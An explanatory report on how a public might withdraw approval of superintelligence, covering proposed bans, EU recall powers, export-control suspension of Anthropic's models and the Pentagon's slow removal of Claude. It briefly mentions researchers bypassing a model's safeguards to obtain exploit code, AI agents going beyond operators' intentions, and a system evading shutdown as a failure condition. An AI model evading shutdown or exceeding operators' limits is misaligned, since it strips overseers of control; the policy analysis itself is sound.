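# Whether a public can withdraw its approval of superintelligence after deployment

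## What a public would approve, and what withdrawing approval would take

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies want to build it within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The signatories want it prohibited until, among other things, the public supports lifting the ban. Legislators in Britain and the United States have since introduced bills to ban superintelligence outright.

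These proposals leave open what happens if a public approves superintelligence and later regrets it. Suppose a country votes yes, companies deploy the systems, and hospitals, banks and ministries come to rely on them. If most voters want the systems gone five years later, could they have them removed? No public has yet approved superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from smaller cases, mainly withdrawals of existing AI systems and of nuclear power, and from arguments in political theory, ethics and economics.

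A public approves superintelligence when it decides, by vote or through its representatives, to permit others to build and use it. The public withdraws its approval when it later decides to end that permission and the decision is carried out, so a vote that leaves the machines running is not yet a withdrawal. These definitions leave open whether approval also counts as consent in the moral sense, meaning a permission that changes what others may rightfully do.

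### What would end each prohibition

The Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" wide agreement among scientists that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and also "strong public buy-in". By late 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures.

Both conditions concern lifting a prohibition, and the text contains nothing about restoring one. It also leaves open who would measure public buy-in and whether the buy-in has to last. The word "before" fits a one-time requirement, though the second condition could also be read as a standing one, under which permission lapses when support does. A gap that matters more in practice is that the prohibition covers only development. A country that reinstated it word for word after deployment would stop the next system but leave the existing ones running. These omissions are not faults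 in an appeal meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but anyone who wants a way to withdraw approval has to look for it in legislation.

The British bill is the more detailed of the two. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, makes it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligent system, with a sentence of up to life imprisonment. Companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, a court must order the forfeiture and destruction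 of the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and every copy and backup, unless investigators need them as evidence.

The draft has no expiry date and sets no condition, scientific or popular, under which the ban would lapse. Only repeal would end it, so in Britain approval would mean a vote in Parliament, with or without a referendum beforehand. A later Parliament could pass the ban again, but a plain repeal would also have removed the draft's other measures: a register of large suppliers of computing power, surprise inspections, notices suspending dangerous activity, and emergency plans that officials must rehearse every six months. The country would then have to attempt its first withdrawal of approval without the tools that the ban's drafters thought necessary for prevention, which is presumably easier than withdrawal.

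In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI. The pause would apply to systems whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would end once a new federal regulator is running and has established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. A public vote is not part of this process. The sponsors name no condition for ending the ban, and Landes notes that Congress would have to act again to reverse it.

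Restoring the ban after such a reversal would require another act. That act would face the same hurdles that had protected the original ban from repeal, since it would have to pass both chambers and the president could veto it. The majority of voters in the example above would need to win majorities in both chambers, and probably the presidency as well.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. That law must also expressly end the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Andrew Gee, an independent member of the Australian parliament, put a similar requirement into a bill of September 2026, according to the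 Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*. Such a clause prevents a prohibition from lapsing by accident or by a minister's decision, but it has no effect after a legislature has deliberately ended the prohibition. Gee's bill also comes closer to providing for withdrawal, because it would require developers of certain advanced systems to build in ways to suspend them or shut them down.

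### Three definitions, and what each would permit

What a public approves when it lifts a ban depends on what the ban covered, and the proposals differ on this. The Statement's threshold is outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is what "superintelligence" means from here on. The American threshold is lower and has already changed. In early September, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By the day the bill was introduced, the press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described systems that exceed human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

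ControlAI's definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't compare the system with human intellect. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) gives almost identical wording for the bill now in Parliament. The listed bodies are the ones a government would send to switch a system off, so repealing a ban based on this definition would permit systems that are, by definition, able to defeat them. Such a system might still comply with every order it received, but the public would depend on that compliance if it later withdrew its approval.

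President Trump uses the word in a fourth way. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and he has ordered that federal documents use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. A future American vote on "super intelligence" might therefore be about AI of any kind.

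### Where the bills stood in December 2026

All of these bills remain proposals. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the American one as unlikely from the start to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and that the bill's two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were then still in committee. The new Congress would have to start over on them, and Trump, still in office, could veto them.

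In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September asking him to back Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, as Stan reported. Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged further progress unlikely without government support. The bill probably was not debated that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber.

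The government's reasons appear in its other statements. Just before the bill was introduced, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that Britain should develop and deploy the most advanced AI, though he also reported several incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. Later that month, a written exchange between Goldsmith and Wood (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, set out the general policy that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Such a regulator can forbid a use within its own field, but ending a general-purpose system altogether is a different power. According to Mondaq, the government had also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" to turn off an AI model in an emergency.

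Burnham's tone had changed by the end of November. He read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the passage in which the Institute's staff said they believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. The next day 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* committed him to seeking international agreement, through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, that humans must always retain control over AI systems and be able to step in when something goes wrong. This is the closest the British government has come to addressing withdrawal, but it still falls some way short, because the commitment could be met by a company's engineers keeping control of a system that the public wants gone.

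### Irreversible effects and irrevocable permission

Discussions of superintelligence often use "irreversible" to describe both effects that nobody can undo and irrevocable permissions, meaning ones that the people who gave them cannot end.

A homeowner who hires a tree surgeon to fell two old oaks can withdraw her permission after the first, but that won't bring the first oak back. Now suppose she grants her neighbour, by deed, a permanent right of way across the garden. A day's work would turn the path back into lawn, but she has no right to do it because she can no longer withdraw her permission.

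A statute permitting superintelligence would usually resemble the first case, because the legislature could repeal it but could not reverse everything the systems had done in the meantime. It would resemble the second if the state had bound itself, for example by treaty or by long contracts with the operators. The common claim that a public can revise a refusal but not an approval draws on both meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Neither case covers the possibility that a public may keep the full right to end a permission but find that nobody carries out the order.

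### Four conditions of effective withdrawal

None of the bills contains a test of whether a withdrawal has worked. The four conditions below are a working test, with no standing in law or in any established theory. A withdrawal is effective if all four hold.

1. The public can still decide freely and has the legal power to act. This fails if the law gives nobody authority to order a shutdown, or if the systems or their owners have gained so much influence over elections and public debate that a majority against them can no longer form.
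2. Those who receive the order carry it out. This fails if operators refuse or move abroad, if officials lack the means to compel them, or if the system itself evades shutdown.
3. Society can bear the loss. This fails if food, power, medicine or defence have come to depend on the systems and nobody can do the work without them, so that the government has to switch them back on.
4. The system does not return. This fails if a copy of the weights survives somewhere, or if people who know how to build such a system build another.

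The four conditions operate on different timescales. Whether an order is given and obeyed is settled within days or weeks, while the public feels the loss over months and years. Even after meeting the other three conditions, the public must keep meeting the fourth for as long as it wants the systems gone.

ControlAI's draft shows how uneven the preparation is, even among people who have thought hard about prohibition. It is strongest on the second condition, where it provides for inspectors, suspension notices and a new offence for each day an operator carries on. On the third, it requires plans to keep government and critical infrastructure running if a superintelligent system is deployed, but these plans address the danger from the system itself, not the disruption from removing it. On the fourth, weights would be destroyed only after a conviction, and the Act would take effect three months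 after royal assent. That delay is harmless if the banned systems do not yet exist, but if Parliament passed the same text against systems already in lawful use, their owners would have three months to send copies abroad. Activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom would not in themselves be an offence, which is one reason the draft obliges ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

### Stopping a system and restoring the world before it

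Effective withdrawal, so defined, means that the systems stop and stay stopped, even if the country does not return to where it was before the vote. Five years of superintelligence might leave behind new medicines, closed firms, abandoned professions, large fortunes and a generation that never learned to do certain work unaided, and shutting down every copy would not reverse any of this.

Many of those who voted for withdrawal would not want the effects of superintelligence reversed, and might be glad to keep the medicines. Others would have voted to get an old livelihood back, and even a perfectly executed shutdown could disappoint them. Their complaint would be about irreversible effects, and it would still be valid if the permission had been revocable throughout and all four conditions had been met.

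A public could also stop much less than the whole. Gee's moratorium on data centres would not automatically close existing ones. After an approval, a halt to new construction would probably be the first measure proposed, since it would not disrupt anyone who already relies on the systems. It would keep the problem from growing, but the majority that wanted the existing systems gone would still have them.

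## Legal powers to take an AI system out of use

If a public approves superintelligence and later changes its mind, someone needs the authority to order the systems switched off. Five kinds of legal instrument could be used to issue that order, and the public has the least say in the fastest ones.

| Instrument | Who decides | How fast it acts | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of a permitting law, or a new ban | The legislature | Usually months, days in an emergency | Everyone in the country |
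| Loss of a licence | A regulator, subject to the courts | Days if safety is at stake, otherwise months or longer | The licence holder |
| Product recall | A regulator, or in the EU the European Commission | Weeks or months | The provider, within that market |
| Export control | The executive | Hours | Companies under the country's law and, through them, users abroad |
| Treaty exit | The government, in some countries with the legislature | Often three months to two years | The state itself |

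If Britain or the United States approved superintelligence by repealing a ban, the legislature would have to pass a new ban to withdraw that approval. There would be no permitting law to repeal, because companies may generally do whatever no law forbids. Legislatures can pass laws quickly when they want to. In April 2025, the British Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law that same day to let ministers keep a steelworks' blast furnaces running.

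Under a licensing system, nobody may operate without permission, so a regulator can stop an operator by revoking its licence. American federal law normally entitles the licence holder to written notice and a chance to correct the problem, but an agency may skip both where public health or safety requires it. The regulator still needs a ground that the licensing law recognises, such as a breach of safety conditions, and a change in public opinion usually isn't one.

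A state may want to leave a treaty, as well as order a shutdown, if the shutdown would break a promise to other states to keep its market open to AI services or to protect foreign investors in them. A country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, while leaving the European Union normally takes up to two years. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments in energy for twenty years after a country has left. If a treaty gave data centres the same protection, a government could still close them, but it might face claims from their foreign owners for twenty years after leaving.

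### The European Union's recall power

The EU's AI Act contains a recall power specifically for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The power became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

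The European Commission can request a recall and fine a provider that refuses, but it cannot itself switch off a model. A company that earned enough from a model might choose to pay the fine rather than recall it.

The Act sets no deadline for a recall. The Commission would normally start by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, its AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. *Article 92* lets it request access to the model, including source code. The office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider then offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, so the procedure can easily end with the model still on the market.

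The European Commission's *Article 3* defines the Act's term "withdrawal" as any measure to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, which is much narrower than a public withdrawing its approval. "Recall" is closer because it includes taking a system out of service and disabling its use. Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning finished applications, whereas Article 93 concerns the models inside them. If the Commission recalled a model, it is unclear how much of the hospital or banking software built on it would also have to be taken out of use.

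A larger difficulty for a public that changes its mind is that the recital on these powers, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, presents withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce providers' obligations. If a model met every obligation, the Commission would have little reason to recall it, however many Europeans had turned against it. Those opponents would need new legislation, which the Commission would have to propose and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to pass.

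The Commission appears not to have used the power so far. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its formal steps have been milder. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter to the European Council that month urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, if necessary by removing models from the market.

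### California's shutdown duty

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers prepare for a shutdown before training a large AI model. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They also had to write down the conditions under which they would do this and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

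Under SB 1047, the decision to shut down a system would have remained mainly with its developer, though the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. The shutdown requirement would not have covered copies that other people had already downloaded. The bill would have helped with the second of the four conditions, that the order is carried out, by requiring developers to have a means of shutdown, but it would have given the public no new way to bring about a shutdown.

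Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 does not require developers to build a shutdown capability or give anyone the power to order a shutdown. In July 2026 members of Congress were proposing that developers include a way to suspend or shut down their models, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

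### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The fullest test so far of a government's power over a deployed model came from export controls, which Congress had not designed for that purpose. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

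At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that had been querying Fable 5 about once a minute. The model last answered just before 9:58 p.m., and a minute later the script received an error message recommending the older Opus 4.8.

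The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

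The government's stated reason was national security. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Kessler told the committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

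Anthropic complied but disputed nearly all of this. It called the bypass narrow, said it had received only verbal evidence, and argued that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. It later reported that all eight other models it had tested, some of them much weaker, could reproduce the exploit. It said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right about the danger, because the most detailed public account of the evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product was at stake.

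Pressure to restore the models built up at once. Anthropic had just filed for a stock market listing, and the sale was at risk because the government might switch off its products at any time, as Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government also had reason to hurry, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. One security executive quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* thought it was too risky for the United States to restrict the models for much longer while China's were advancing. On 23 June a legal technology company sued to overturn the order.

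On 26 June the department allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

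### How far the case carries over to superintelligence

The suspension is good evidence that when a single company holds a model on servers it controls and obeys the law, a government can have the model switched off worldwide in under five hours, even against the company's wishes. That meets the second condition very well.

The order is much weaker evidence that a public could do the same. Nobody voted on it, in Congress or elsewhere, and the official who imposed the restriction could lift it with another letter. A majority that wanted a system gone could do little through this power unless the president was willing to act.

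The worldwide shutdown was also partly an accident. The order allowed American citizens and permanent residents to keep using both models, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that business customers work out which of their users were foreign nationals. If AI companies learn to do the same, the next such order could leave a model available to most people in the country that issued it. Export control is therefore poorly suited to a public that wants to remove a system from its own hospitals and ministries.

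The order might not have survived in court either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule on foreigners inside the United States applies to a "release" of technology or source code. People who use Fable 5 get answers to their questions but never see the weights or the code, and the department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can train a copycat model on enough of those answers. The essay counters that the same rule exempts compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with effort. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted the law already covered it.

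The third condition, that society can bear the loss, was hardly tested. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had had access to it for only three days. Few organisations could have come to depend on it in that time, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The Pentagon's removal of Claude, which its staff had used for longer, is a better guide to the disruption caused by removing a system people depend on.

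On the fourth condition, the order did not require Anthropic to destroy the weights, and the same model was back after 18 days. Wingrove and Metz reported that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns. The order was a suspension, and both sides expected the model to return. Because nobody was trying to impose a permanent ban, the episode does not show how long a government could keep a profitable system out of use if it intended to do so permanently.

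### When the system runs abroad

Laws are easiest to enforce against computers inside the country and companies based there. The United States was able to cut off Europeans' access to Fable 5 because its developer, Anthropic, is American. Some European lawmakers described this as a "kill switch" in Washington's hands, according to Sobhan. The Europeans who lost access had no vote on the decision, and a European majority would have no comparable power to shut down an American model everywhere.

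A public could have a model removed from its own market even if its developer is based abroad. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by ETO Agora, applies the law to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established. Italy tried something similar on its own in March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, but people there could still reach it by routing their connection through another country. A company with no offices, assets or paying customers in Europe could ignore such an order.

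Even full compliance would only keep the system out of that market. It would still run elsewhere, and foreign competitors, armies and governments would still use it. A recall in one market would therefore do little for a public that regretted superintelligence because it feared the system itself.

Enforcement against a foreign company can also bring its government into the dispute. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. A recall of a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

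An AI company's home government has the most power over the company's system, but only while the system stays within reach. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial-numbered goods that inspectors can trace. A model that runs only on one company's servers has such a chokepoint. Once a copy of the weights is running in a country that refuses to cooperate, an order from the home government no longer stops that copy.

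## How dependence raises the cost of withdrawal

A public that turned against superintelligence after five years would have built much of its daily life around it, unlike the customers who lost Fable 5 after three days. Entrenchment means that a technology becomes harder to do without the more people use it. It mainly threatens the third condition of effective withdrawal, that society can bear the loss. It can also undermine the second, because people who would suffer from a shutdown have a reason to carry it out slowly.

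### How a technology becomes hard to give up

A hospital that starts using an AI system to read scans might have its radiologists keep reading every scan themselves for the first few months, with the system as a second opinion. If the hospital cancelled during that time, it would lose little more than the rest of its subscription.

The hospital then spends money on rebuilding its records software to supply the system with data, buying scanners that suit it and reorganising its clinics around faster results. Most of that money is wasted if the system is withdrawn.

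Next, the old way of working disappears. The hospital doesn't replace radiologists who retire, its trainees read fewer scans, and it scraps the older equipment. Until this point, the hospital could have returned to the old way by spending money, but now it also needs time, because a new radiologist in Britain takes more than ten years to train, including medical school.

Finally, other people begin to rely on the hospital's results. Family doctors refer more patients because scans come back quickly, and a smaller hospital nearby closes its department and sends its scans over. These people never chose the system and may not know they depend on it. The hospital's own accounts no longer show the full cost of withdrawing the system, and a government that ordered its removal might discover some of the effects only when services failed.

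Nobody has to intend any of this. The cost would rise even if the system's owners did nothing to resist withdrawal.

### Arthur's increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known mathematical account of why a technology becomes harder to abandon as more people use it, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Some users naturally prefer A and others B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers improve whatever sells.

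Suppose someone who prefers technology A values it at 10 and technology B at 8, and each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value. She compares 10 + n_A with 8 + n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier users. Once B is more than two users ahead, she chooses B even though she would otherwise prefer A. People who preferred B from the start choose it too, so every new user then chooses B and its lead keeps growing. Arthur showed that under these conditions one technology is certain to take over the market eventually. Which one does so depends on chance, and it may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

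In the model, a government that waits to reverse the outcome has to pay a larger subsidy. When B is 3 users ahead, a subsidy of just over 1 is enough to get the next natural A user to choose A. When B is 100 ahead, the subsidy has to exceed 98.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed how often this happens. They argued that the standard example, the survival of the QWERTY keyboard against a supposedly better rival, rests on poor evidence, and that if a switch would bring large gains, somebody can usually profit from organising it. This is a good reason to doubt that markets are full of inferior technologies that nobody can escape. It is less reassuring about a system that harms people who neither sell it nor use it, because the gains from removing it would not go to anyone who could sell an alternative.

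In Arthur's model, users always have a rival technology to move to. A public withdrawing from superintelligence might have no comparable alternative, in which case it would lose more by withdrawing than his model implies.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new and still easy to change, a public usually doesn't know enough about its effects to see the need to change it. By the time the effects are plain, the technology has become so much a part of economic life that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission that thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

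Collingridge advised decision-makers to preserve some control by favouring technologies that remain easy to correct and by continuing to look for signs of error after they had chosen. Governments have also phased out well-established products such as leaded petrol, so the dilemma is a tendency with exceptions. It still weakens the argument that a country can safely approve superintelligence because it can always change its mind after seeing the results, since withdrawal becomes harder as those results emerge.

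A small calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that keeping a system will do 10 units of harm in total. Removing it at the moment of approval would do 1 unit of harm, counting the benefits people would lose, and that amount doubles every year. Withdrawal is worthwhile only while it prevents more harm than it causes.

| Years since approval | Harm avoided | Cost of withdrawal | Net gain |
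|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | −6 |

After t years the cost of withdrawal is 2^t, which reaches 10, the size of the harm, when t is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 years. If the public discovers the harm after four years, it is right to regret its approval and, on these numbers, also right to leave the system running. Making the harm ten times larger extends the window for withdrawal by only another 3.3 years, to about 6.6. Halving the speed of entrenchment, so that the cost doubles every two years, extends it by the same amount.

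The numbers are invented, and the steady doubling is the most doubtful assumption. The cost probably levels off once everyone who might use a system is using it. If it stopped rising at 8, the window for withdrawal would never close. The cost can also fall if a good substitute appears. If the harm were the loss of human control over the future, it would outweigh almost any cost of withdrawal, though the public would still have to be able to survive the withdrawal.

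### Skill loss among Polish endoscopists

Some direct evidence supports the third step in the hospital example, the loss of old skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) measured the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

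At the end of 2021, as part of a trial, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious tissue on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the tool's help. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with unassisted ones from the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

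If the tool caused the drop, a hospital that stopped using it would find adenomas in about six fewer patients per hundred than it did before adopting AI. A government that estimated the harm of withdrawal from how well people managed before deployment would underestimate it.

The study can't establish that the tool caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed over the same months. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than unaided doctors had achieved earlier. Lost skill could explain that if it outweighed the tool's help, but so could heavier workloads or a different mix of patients. The researchers also did not test whether performance recovers once the AI is gone for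 good. That matters more for withdrawal, because the public could cope with a few months of worse performance but perhaps not with the loss of a profession's knowledge.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The most closely reported case of an organisation removing an AI system it depended on began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider and called the decision final (Bloomberg Government, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026).

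In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, the company's family of AI models, for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). So the Pentagon was giving up a product it had wanted to use more freely, and many of its staff did not want to lose it.

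Claude had been on the military's classified networks for less than two years, for much of that time as the only large language model publicly known to be there. Its most important role was inside Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. Analysts gathered satellite images and drone footage in Maven, which fed them to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. This account comes from a BBC report of 5 October, which MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

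The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement. American forces reportedly used Claude in the strikes, within hours of the order to stop using it. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Anthropic's products.

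Reuters reported, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that some users were resisting the order to replace Claude. One Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. An IT contractor said that career staff hated the order because they had only just got military users comfortable with AI. Others complied, and one official said that "no one wants to end their career over this". Some people went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

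Small contractors moved faster. Within days of the order, ten start-ups backed by one defence investor had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They had strong reasons to obey because they depended on defence contracts, and they presumably had less built on Claude than Maven did.

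Claude was still in use when the six months ended on 27 August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude in the last days of September for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and several of them described it as part of Maven. Michael had an interest in reporting progress, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude, so it is hard to say which account was more accurate.

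On Monday 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline, the department told the BBC that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. The removal may not have been total. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a CNBC interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he said that it was not doing so for "war activities", for supply-chain activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow.

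### Why the removal took 220 days

The department has not explained why it missed its deadline. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that it is simple to take one model out and install another. Adapting the software and its users to the new model was the slow part. Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and one of Reuters' sources said that the company would have to rebuild parts of its software. Users also had to learn a new model's mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones.

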